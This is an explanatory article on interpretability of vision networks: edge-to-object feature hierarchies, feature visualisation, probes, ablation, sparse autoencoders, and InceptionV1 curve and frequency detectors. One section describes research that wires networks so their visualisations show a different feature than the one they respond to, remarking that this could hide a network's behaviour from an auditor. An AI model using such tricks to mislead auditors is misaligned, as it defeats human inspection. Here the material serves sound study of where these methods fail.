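# What intermediate features end-to-end networks learn from raw image pixels

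## What end-to-end networks are, and what it means for one to have a feature

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a computer fits to examples. In computer vision, the input is an image, represented as a grid of brightness values for each pixel and colour. The output depends on the task, and might be a label such as "dog" or the angle at which to turn a steering wheel. End-to-end training means fitting all the weights at once, from raw pixels to final output, with no target for any step in between. People choose the examples, the layout of the network and the final target, but training determines what the network computes in between, so researchers have to find that out by experiment.

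### From hand-built steps to training on pixels

For a long time engineers built vision systems as pipelines of steps, each with a purpose a person could name. In a self-driving car, one program finds edges in the camera image, another picks out the edges that form lane markings, a planner draws a path between them, and a controller turns the path into a steering command. An engineer can check each step separately, for instance by drawing the detected lane markings over the video. In object recognition, the first step was usually a fixed formula such as SIFT or HOG. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) describes both as histograms of edge-filter responses arranged in blocks. The histograms record how much edge there is at each angle in each patch of the image. A classifier then learned to turn them into labels.

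Most vision researchers thought this was the only way to do it. In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the field's leading conference once rejected a neural-network paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Their network, now known as AlexNet, changed many minds. It learned from about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

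*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) argues for training a network end to end to steer from camera images. Its argument is that engineers choose intermediate steps such as lane detection partly because people can interpret them, which doesn't guarantee the best final performance. The paper also concedes that no one can cleanly separate the part of the network that extracts features from the part that controls the wheel.

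### Layers, filters and receptive fields

AlexNet and most of its successors in the following years were convolutional networks. Convolution means sliding a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At every position the computer multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products.

A 3×3 filter in which every row is (-1, 0, 1) detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. On a patch whose three columns have brightness 10, 10 and 200, each row gives -10 + 0 + 200 = 190, so the filter outputs 3 × 190 = 570. On a uniform patch, the -1 and the 1 cancel and the output is 0, however bright the patch is. A horizontal edge also gives 0, because brightness does not change along any row. The detector is crude, because it also outputs 0 when centered on a bright vertical line one pixel wide (columns of 10, 200 and 10).

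An edge that runs the other way, from bright to dark, gives -570. Most of these networks then apply a simple rule called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The number that remains is the activation at that position. A unit is one such filter applied everywhere in the image, so its output is a whole map of activations. (The literature also calls it a neuron, a channel or simply a filter.)

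A layer is a set of units side by side. AlexNet's first layer has 96 units, each with a filter 11 pixels high, 11 wide and three colours deep. The second layer applies its filters to the first layer's maps instead of to pixels, which makes complicated detectors possible in principle. A second-layer unit with positive weights in the right places on a vertical-edge map and a horizontal-edge map would respond most strongly to a corner. Between some layers the network pools, keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so exact position matters less. The last layers combine the resulting activations into one score per class.

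The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can affect it. A single 3×3 filter has a receptive field 3 pixels across, and a 3×3 filter on top of another has one 5 pixels across. Receptive fields grow faster when filters move several pixels at a time, as AlexNet's first-layer filters do, or when the network pools. For an input 224 pixels wide, AlexNet's five convolutional layers have receptive fields of 11, 51, 99, 131 and 163 pixels, calculated from its filter sizes and steps. A fifth-layer unit could therefore respond to a whole dog's head that fills half the picture, depending on its training, while a first-layer unit cannot.

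### Training by gradient descent

Before training, the weights are typically small random numbers and the filters detect nothing in particular. Training then runs through the examples and computes a loss for each, a number that measures how far the output was from the target. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every weight w, how the loss L would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

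w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.01. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, who trained a close relative of AlexNet, applied this rule to batches of 128 images and went through 1.3 million images 70 times. It took around 12 days on one graphics card.

The edge example shows how a filter can take shape this way. The filter's sum changes with each weight at a rate equal to the brightness of the pixel under that weight. On the patch with columns 10, 10 and 200, that rate is 200 for the weights on the right and 10 for those on the left. If a higher activation there would have lowered the loss, the update raises the right-hand weights twenty times as much as the left-hand ones. Over many positions and images, such updates gradually adjust each filter to respond to patterns that help the final output.

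The formula contains only the final loss, with no term that rewards edges, wheels or lane markings or penalises a cue that happens to accompany the target in the training photographs. If most of the boats in the data are on water, responding to water also lowers the loss.

### The expectation: edges, then parts, then objects

Even so, researchers had a fairly definite idea of which features would form in the intermediate layers. In the standard account, given by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the network learns its features from data rather than having people design them. The first layer typically represents edges at particular places and angles, the second detects small arrangements of edges, the third may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts.

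The idea predates these networks, and a well-known version describes human vision. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people first extract edges, which yields something like a line drawing. They then divide the drawing where the outline bends sharply inwards, and identify each piece as one of about 36 simple volumes, called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. Five properties of edges are enough to tell geons apart, and all five mostly survive a change of viewpoint: whether the edges are curved, line up, run parallel, are symmetrical or end at a common point. In this theory, people recognise an object by matching its arrangement of geons to memory, so they see a cylinder with a curved handle as a cup if the handle is on the side and as a pail if it goes across the top.

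Biederman compared geons to the roughly 44 phonemes that make up all English words. He thought colour and texture were secondary in quickly recognising most objects, though he allowed that objects like hairbrushes probably need a description of their texture too. His theory was about human vision, not artificial networks, and his evidence came from people who looked at briefly shown pictures. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, neuroscientists and psychologists had long suspected that vision relies on a hierarchy of feature detectors, but they had no idea how such a hierarchy could be learned until backpropagation provided a way.

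AlexNet's first layer looked like evidence that a network can learn visual features when it is trained only to name objects. The layer's weights line up with pixels, so each of its 96 filters can be viewed as a small picture. Many are striped patterns at a particular angle and width, which in effect detect edges, and others are blobs of colour.

Deeper layers are harder to inspect because their weights apply to other activations, not to pixels. Zeiler and Fergus addressed this by running the network backwards. They kept one strong activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and passed the result down through reversed versions of the layers to get an image. That image shows which structures in the original photograph produced the activation. They did this for a random selection of units, using each unit's nine strongest activations across a large set of photographs. Layer 2 showed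 corners and combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 showed printed text and textures such as mesh patterns. Layer 4 showed dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses.

They also tested whether the network responded to specific parts of a face. They masked the same part in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the activations changed, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. In layer 5, the eyes and nose scored between 0.067 and 0.079, while randomly chosen regions scored 0.107. By layer 7, the difference had nearly disappeared, with scores of about 0.069 for the eyes and nose and 0.073 for random regions. The sample was small, but the result suggests that layer 5 carried some information that distinguishes parts of a face.

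The pictures fit the expected order, in which shapes build into parts, well enough to make it memorable, but there are exceptions. Textures take up much of layer 3, and one layer-5 unit, whose nine photographs seemed to have nothing in common, responds to the grass in the background. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method failed to give sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without max pooling. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objects that interpreting such pictures is subjective, since it usually rests on the authors' own inspection. Researchers later counted the units that match object parts, which is a fairer test than a selection of pictures.

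### Present, decodable, used

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes researchers as divided over whether networks contain meaningful features. Some consider it almost trivially true that networks do, while others think that past examples were mistakes. The paper suggests that researchers disagree partly because people lack clear words for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates with an object.

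Saying that a network has a feature can mean three different things. The feature is *present* if some unit's activation changes depending on whether the feature is in the image. It is *decodable* if someone can read it from a layer's activations, normally with a probe, which is a small, usually linear model trained for that purpose. It is *used* if changing it inside the network changes the output.

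A toy network that scores pictures for "car" illustrates the difference. Each picture may contain a wheel, lettering, both or neither. One layer of the network has two units. Unit A outputs 1 for a wheel plus 1 for lettering. Unit B outputs 1 for a wheel plus 1 if there is no lettering. The car score is A + B.

| Picture | A | B | A − B | Car score (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
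| Lettering only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel only | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Wheel and lettering | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Lettering is present in unit A, since adding it always raises A by 1. But it can't be decoded from A alone, because A is 1 both for lettering without a wheel and for a wheel without lettering. It can be decoded perfectly from both units, because A − B is 1 when there is lettering and −1 when there is not. But the network does not use it, since adding lettering inside the network, by raising A by 1 and lowering B by 1, leaves the car score unchanged.

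If the last step is 2A + B instead, the same intervention raises the score by 1, so this second network does use lettering. The layer's activations are the same as before, so no probe on that layer could distinguish the two networks.

Switching off a unit to see what changes is called ablation. When a picture has only lettering, switching off unit A in the original toy network lowers the picture's score from 1 to 0. This proves that the network uses unit A. The network does not use lettering, though it would be easy to conclude from this result that it does.

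Units rather like A exist in real networks. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such units polysemantic, and they define a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of units. A single unit is the simplest case, and A − B is another example. Agrawal and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion about AlexNet's fifth layer, where they found that a few units behave like detectors for one class but most of the information is spread over several units that have to fire together. They also point out that the images that activate a unit most strongly prove little about it, because even if the top ten are all cats, its response to every other cat is still unknown.

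*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a network uses a feature by swapping activations between inputs. In its example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one location inside it holds the sum of the first two. The network is run on 1, 2 and 3, but the activations at that location are replaced with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. The output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the hypothesis is right, and stays at 6 if nothing later in the network depends on that location. The hypothesis is accepted only if the output matches its prediction for every pair of inputs. The paper also constructs a small network in which a probe succeeds on information that, by design, plays no causal role.

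A trained network can end up in that state without anyone designing it. One likely reason, given in *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), is that the probed property correlates with something else the network does use. A failed probe is ambiguous too, since the information may be there in a form that a simple probe misses. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probe accuracy of at least 0.999 at every layer of two large models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along a single direction had the intended effect in Chameleon-7B. In the part of BAGEL that handles understanding, neither a single direction nor a larger set of them had a selective effect, apparently because the information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

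An image classifier had shown a similar gap years earlier. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a car and recorded the activation of the strongest unit in layer 5 and the probability of the correct label. The unit responded to the text on the car, but the probability was most sensitive to the wheel. A person who looked only at the most active unit would have named the wrong feature. Because the experiment changed pixels rather than activations, it shows that the output depended on the region around the wheel, but not which feature inside the network was responsible.

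## How researchers look inside a network, and how far the methods can be trusted

Researchers can study a unit by observing what it does on many images, or by changing it and checking what happens to the output. Pictures of what activates a unit give evidence about whether a feature is present. Probes test whether the feature can be decoded from the network's activations, and ablation tests whether the network uses it. Two newer methods, sparse autoencoders and block-sparse featurizers, search for features that several units carry jointly.

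### Strongest-activating images and feature visualisation

The simplest method is to run a whole dataset through the network, record how strongly each image activates a unit, and look at the top few. These are ordinary photographs, so they show how the unit responds to the kind of input the network normally gets. But they make it hard to separate features that occur together. Dog eyes almost always come with dog faces, so nine photographs of dogs may not reveal which of the two the unit responds to. To look beyond the top images, Gorton (2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*) divided the range from zero to the highest activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images from each.

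Feature visualisation is meant to separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Instead of searching a dataset, a computer constructs an image x* that activates the unit as strongly as possible:

x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, usually averaged over all positions in the image. R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search starts from random noise and repeats a small step:

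x ← x + η · ∂/∂x [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

This is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

Without the regulariser, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe three kinds of remedy in *Feature Visualization* (2017). One penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also discourages real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up. The last uses a separate model of what natural images look like. It gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the separate model.

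A single optimised image can still mislead. For one unit in InceptionV1, the image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images together, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

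The same technique reveals polysemantic units, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues attribute them to superposition, in which the network spreads one feature across many units, presumably so that it can represent more features than it has units. Polysemantic units make a network much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the connection between them mixes 25 possible relationships.

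### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit's response

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic images made by feature visualisation or natural photographs from the dataset.

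People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with natural ones. Without any reference images, they were close to chance (50%). When they were correct, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average with natural images. The first experiment had only ten participants, but the gap was larger in a second experiment with 23, where people were correct 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with natural ones. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had singled out as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones.

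The test images were natural, which could be seen as giving natural reference images an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how units behave on natural images. They also point out that their design made it easier to perform well, since the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range.

The main argument for synthetic images is that they isolate causes, which the earlier experiment did not test. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square in a different place. One square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible, and the other to keep it as high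 as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. They chose correctly about 67% of the time with synthetic reference images, 66% to 67% with natural images or other alternatives, and 60% with no reference images. So synthetic images gave people a little causal information, but no more than ordinary photographs did.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found no sign that larger or more accurate networks have clearer units, even though larger networks have more room to give each feature its own unit. They repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with 767 units from nine models, collecting more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had trained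 on 400 million images instead of about one million. With natural reference images, people scored around 80% for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on InceptionV1.

Even the 80% figure overstates how easy the units are to understand. When the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy fell sharply in both models they tried. With synthetic reference images, it fell almost to chance. People could often recognise what activates a unit most strongly, but they had much less idea of how it behaves otherwise. This problem affects strongest-activating photographs as well as synthetic images.

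### Networks that produce misleading visualisations

A visualisation can also be completely wrong about what a unit does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that demonstrate this. They started with an InceptionV1 unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. They wired these into a new unit A, whose behaviour amounts to:

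A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number, say 1,000. On a photograph, E is 1. The first term is then 0, because D − 1,000 is negative, and the second is F, so A responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so the second term vanishes and A equals D. The optimisation therefore produces a doughnut, although A ignores doughnuts in every photograph that E classifies correctly.

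The team built a circuit like this for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit's visualisation was that of a different unit. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, the visualisation was the Mona Lisa. The team also made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, another image-recognition network, yield nearly identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy. They did this without a classifier, by adding units that stay inactive on photographs and switch on only at the much higher activations that optimisation reaches.

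Someone who wanted to hide a network's behaviour from an auditor could use such tricks, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They visualised its output units, such as the one for "cat", fed the resulting images back into the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those for real photographs of the same class. They scored similarity on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third, so the synthetic images reached the output largely through different activations from real photographs. The test covered only output units, so it doesn't show how reliable visualisations of intermediate units are.

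They also proved a limit on how well visualisations can predict a unit's activation. Suppose someone knows the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and both values, and wants to predict its activation for another image. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another function with the same extremes and very different values elsewhere. This is a worst-case result, and it does not show that the activations of units trained on photographs usually vary so erratically.

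Researchers who use feature visualisation can reasonably reply that they do not rely on it alone. Olah and colleagues made this case in 2020, before any of these tests appeared. They treat visualisation as one of seven checks on a proposed feature. They argue that it establishes a causal link between the image and the unit's activation, because the optimisation adds everything in the image to raise that activation. Photographs from the dataset then show whether the unit also responds to something else. Olah and colleagues also draw artificial test images, rotate photographs to see when the response fades, read the weights into and out of the unit, and rebuild the detector by setting weights by hand.

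Much of this evidence does not depend on pictures made by optimisation, so the criticism does not apply to it. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other methods. However, Olah and colleagues say they spent thousands of hours studying individual units, and that several of the checks become laborious for complex features such as dog heads. A visualisation published without those checks is much weaker evidence.

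### Probes, and what they can read from an untrained network

If h is the list of a layer's activations for an image, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A researcher fits W and b to examples labelled with the property of interest, such as whether the image contains a wheel, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

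A probe that scores well on new images may have learned the property by itself from a detailed record of the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language model, but the problem is the same for images. Their probes had to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a set of 45. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

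selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses arbitrary labels. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0. A more complex probe, with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Because the complex probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, its score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

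Control tasks have problems too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels, making it the least selective of those compared by this measure, although other experiments in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps a probe learn random labels. If a layer clearly records which word it is processing, for example, a probe can easily learn even arbitrary labels for each word. Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents selectivity as the answer to doubts about high probe accuracy, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that all 50 of its main probes of language models beat controls trained on shuffled labels.

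Even a highly selective probe may recover information that the network doesn't use, and some of that information is present before training begins. Suppose two pixels have brightness p and q, and two filters with arbitrary weights output u = 2p + q and v = p − q. A linear probe can recover p exactly, as (u + v)/3, even though the filters are untrained. An untrained network has many random filters, and although ReLU and pooling discard some information about the image, much of it remains. Hewitt and Liang point out more generally that if a layer preserves all of its input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from that layer.

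*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) studied what training adds to this starting point, using synthetic images to control which features predicted the label. Training made the predictive features easier to decode but only partly suppressed the others, so a probe could still find features that were useless for the task. When two features predicted the label equally well, the network favoured the one that was easier to decode linearly before training. Sometimes an easy feature that predicted the label only weakly even suppressed a harder one that predicted it better. A probe's accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the same probe's accuracy on an untrained copy of the network.

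### Ablation

Ablation tests use directly. A researcher measures the network's accuracy on a set of images, sets one unit's activations to zero at every position, runs the same images again and compares the results, often class by class. Some researchers substitute the unit's average activation instead, since zero may be a value that later layers rarely receive from it. To remove a feature that lies along a direction d instead of in one unit, they subtract that part of the activations:

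h ← h − (h · d) d

where d has length 1. The rest of the layer stays as it was.

If accuracy drops when a researcher removes part of a network, the network uses that part, but the drop doesn't show which feature mattered, as with unit A in the toy network. The result is harder to interpret when accuracy doesn't drop. If two units both detect wheels and either is enough to identify a car, removing one changes nothing, even though the network relies on wheels. A unit that people can understand isn't necessarily important, either. Borowski and colleagues mention 2018 work by Morcos and others suggesting that units with easily understood features matter less to a network than other units do.

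### Sparse autoencoders and block-sparse featurizers

Feature visualisation and ablation work best if each unit, or a direction the researcher already knows, corresponds to one feature. A sparse autoencoder searches for the directions. It approximates a layer's activations h as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(h) is a non-negative number that measures how strongly feature i is active. Training minimises the approximation error plus λ times the sum of all the fᵢ(h). The second term pushes most of these values to zero, so each image activates only a few features.

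The toy car network with units A and B illustrates this decomposition. With no wheel and no lettering, its activations (A, B) are (0, 1). A wheel adds (1, 1) and lettering adds (1, −1). An autoencoder that found these two directions would describe the activations for all four pictures exactly, with one number for the wheel and one for lettering, even though each unit responds to both features. It would also include lettering as a feature of the layer, although the car score ignores it. Researchers therefore need to test features from a sparse autoencoder by intervention, too, before concluding that the network uses them.

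Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as units. One unit that Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise split into separate features for brightness gradients at different angles, colour contrast and striped patterns. Another, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a detector for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries. The method also found curve detectors that no single unit had revealed. But the result depends on the settings. One feature that still combined two different curves grew weaker as Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, λ. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples, not a systematic evaluation.

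A sparse autoencoder also assumes that each feature is a single direction, which suits a feature that is simply more or less present. It suits a feature with internal variety less well, such as a curve that can face any way, because the autoencoder has to cover the possibilities with many separate directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace each direction with a block, a small group of directions that switch on or off together:

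h ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Each D is a set of b directions, and each z is a list of b numbers that gives a position among them. Two of the three versions tested keep only the k blocks with the largest z and set the rest to zero. The size of z shows how strongly the feature is present, and the position it gives shows which variety of the feature it is. With b = 1, the method reduces to a kind of sparse autoencoder.

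Fel and colleagues first tested this on artificial data made by adding together known shapes such as circles and spheres. Their three block-sparse featurizers recovered, on average, between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. This was a favourable test, because they generated the data from the same assumption they built into the method.

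The true features behind real activations are unknown, so the researchers measured how many bits it takes to describe the activations to a given accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits because only the active blocks have to be identified, not each active direction. With four blocks of two directions each, identifying the one active block takes 2 bits, while identifying two active directions out of eight takes about 4.8. In DINOv3, a large vision model that learns without labels, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than a sparse autoencoder's at every setting compared. In InceptionV1, a single block covered the curves that earlier methods had divided among many detectors.

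The method's own developers, at the company Goodfire and several universities, made these comparisons, and they describe their analysis of both networks as purely statistical. They ran their interventions on SDXL, a model that generates images. Changing the position within a block for pretzels changed the shape of the pretzel in the generated picture, which is evidence that SDXL uses the block. They did not run an equivalent test on the curve block in InceptionV1.

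## Edges, curves and simple shapes in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is one of the most closely studied image classifiers, largely because of work by Olah and colleagues at OpenAI. They looked at all 1,056 units in the network's first five layers and sorted most of them into families, such as detectors for lines at different angles. These families formed even though the network was trained only to classify ImageNet photographs.

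The team sorted units into families using its own judgement. It suspects that some families reflect real groupings in the network, but describes others as categories of convenience. It spent months on one family, the curve detectors, and only a few minutes on many other units. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

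### From edge filters to object boundaries

As in AlexNet, most first-layer units detect either edges or contrasts between colours. The edge detectors resemble Gabor filters, which have parallel stripes of positive and negative weights that fade towards the outside. They almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, and both are useful because the ReLU sets negative outputs to 0. After the ReLU, the 3×3 edge filter described earlier outputs 570 on an edge that runs from dark to bright and 0 on the same edge reversed. A filter with the signs flipped outputs 0 on the first edge and 570 on the second.

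A second-layer unit that adds these two outputs gets 570 in both cases, so it detects the edge whichever side is brighter. Many second-layer units work like this and also combine several filters with similar angles, which makes them fairly insensitive to the edge's exact position. Complex cells in the visual cortex behave similarly.

Units in the third layer combine edges from a 3×3 neighbourhood into the first simple shapes. About 25% of them detect lines, responding more strongly to a single longer line than to a patch of short stripes. Others detect tiny curves, corners or lines that spread apart, and one detects a very small circle. All of these detectors also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shape. Many other units in the layer respond to textures and colours.

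The fourth layer, 3a, has a much wider variety of features. Some of its units combine small curves to detect circles, including eyes, and others combine lines to detect triangles. The triangle detectors are named for what activates them most strongly, but later layers often use them to detect several edges at once, or combine them with many other units to detect boundaries that bulge outwards. Layer 3a also has units that detect the absence of colour. Nearly all their large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so any strong colour lowers their activation.

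In the fifth layer, 3b, some units detect the boundaries of objects. An edge detector responds to a change in brightness or colour, while a boundary detector combines several cues, such as edges, colour contrasts and changes in texture. Its response depends little on the direction of the change. Other units in 3b detect spirals, S-shapes, places where fur parts, and very small heads.

Many units in 3b have no simple description. Some seem to be early steps towards detecting a particular part of an animal's body, but also respond to many other things. Automatic labels don't necessarily help. A program that matched units to labelled objects paired one unit in 3b with cats, although the unit appears to detect whiskers that point left. Features become more specific through layers 4a to 4e. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found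 complex geometric shapes in part of 4a, followed by animals in particular poses and then features specific to certain breeds of dog.

### High-low frequency detectors

The boundary detectors get some of their input from 15 units in layer 3a that the researchers had not expected to find. Each responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and coarse or smooth patterns on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) calls fine detail high frequency because the brightness changes many times over a short distance.

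This combination often occurs when a camera focuses on an object and blurs the background, as in a photograph of a hummingbird with sharp head feathers. But the units also respond to watermark text and to the line where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, so they detect a change in the level of detail whether or not it marks the boundary of an object.

Researchers tested the units on images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, varying the angle of the dividing line and the difference between the patterns. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

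The weights show how the units work. Their strongest inputs come from two groups of units in the third layer, one that responds to fine textures (H) and one that responds to coarse textures (L), both largely regardless of angle. A simplified detector for fine detail on the left and coarse patterns on the right would compute:

A = ReLU(H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left)

If H is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and L is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, then A is 2. If the image has the same texture on both sides, the terms cancel and A is 0. A detector for a different angle needs only a different arrangement of the same two inputs. Tests with drawn patterns confirmed that one group responds more strongly to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones.

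Of the 20 units in the next layer, 3b, with the strongest connections to the high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries. One of them, 3b:345, detects vertical boundaries and responds in roughly the same way whichever side has the fine detail. Other units have negative weights from the high-low frequency detectors, so a change in detail lowers their activation, which helps them detect regions where an object continues without a break.

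Nobody was looking for these units, so the researchers are less likely to have merely seen what they expected. The weights are also direct evidence that the next layer uses these units, although they do not show how much the network's final label depends on them.

### Testing the ten curve detectors

It is harder to confirm that a unit detects curves than that it detects edges, because curves are only slightly more complicated than edges and often appear with particular objects. Layer 3b contains ten units that the OpenAI team calls curve detectors. According to Olah and colleagues, these units respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to curves in a particular orientation.

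The team makes three claims about each of these units: the curve itself activates it, rather than something that accompanies curves (causality); it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures (generality); and it has no other significant function (purity).

The team examined unit 3b:379 most closely. It fires in only 11% of cases across the dataset, and many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks. To check whether it was a clock detector, the team traced its activations back to layer 3a. Before the ReLU, a unit's activation is a weighted sum in which each term is one earlier unit's contribution. The team used feature visualisation to turn these contributions into a picture for each photograph, and the pictures showed curves. Images optimised to activate the unit also consistently showed curves, even when the team rewarded variety among them. Together, these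 results are good evidence that curves cause the unit to fire.

To test the unit's purity, one of the researchers sampled a fixed number of images from each range of activation, over 800 in total. Without seeing how strongly each image activated the unit, he sorted them by hand into curves that faced the preferred way, imperfect curves, curves that faced more than 45 degrees away, and images without a curve. His labels matched the activations well, and the images that activated the unit strongly were reliably curves.

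But the unit rarely fires strongly. Most of its activations are weak, and he could see no curve in many of the images that produced them. After the team adjusted for how often each level of activation occurs, most images labelled as curves also appeared to activate the unit only weakly or not at all. The team attributes this at least partly to labelling mistakes, which have a large effect because clear curves are uncommon.

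To judge which activations matter most, the team multiplied each one by how often it occurs, so an activation of 10 that occurs 100 times counts as much as an activation of 500 that occurs twice. Curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the unit's expected activation. The team thinks the rest comes from labelling errors and noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. When it traced the contributions, it found faint curves in many of the images labelled as having none. The explanation is plausible, but the team looked for these faint curves only after the labels had failed to match the unit's activations, and one of its own members had labelled the images, so the evidence for purity is weaker than the evidence for causality.

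To test the unit more generally, the team drew its own curves so that it could change one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, and the unit tolerated a wide range of radii. It responded partially to straight edges at certain angles, which makes sense because a straight line is like a curve with an infinite radius. The team also drew two straight lines that met at a corner and gradually rounded the corner. The unit responded more strongly as the corner became rounder.

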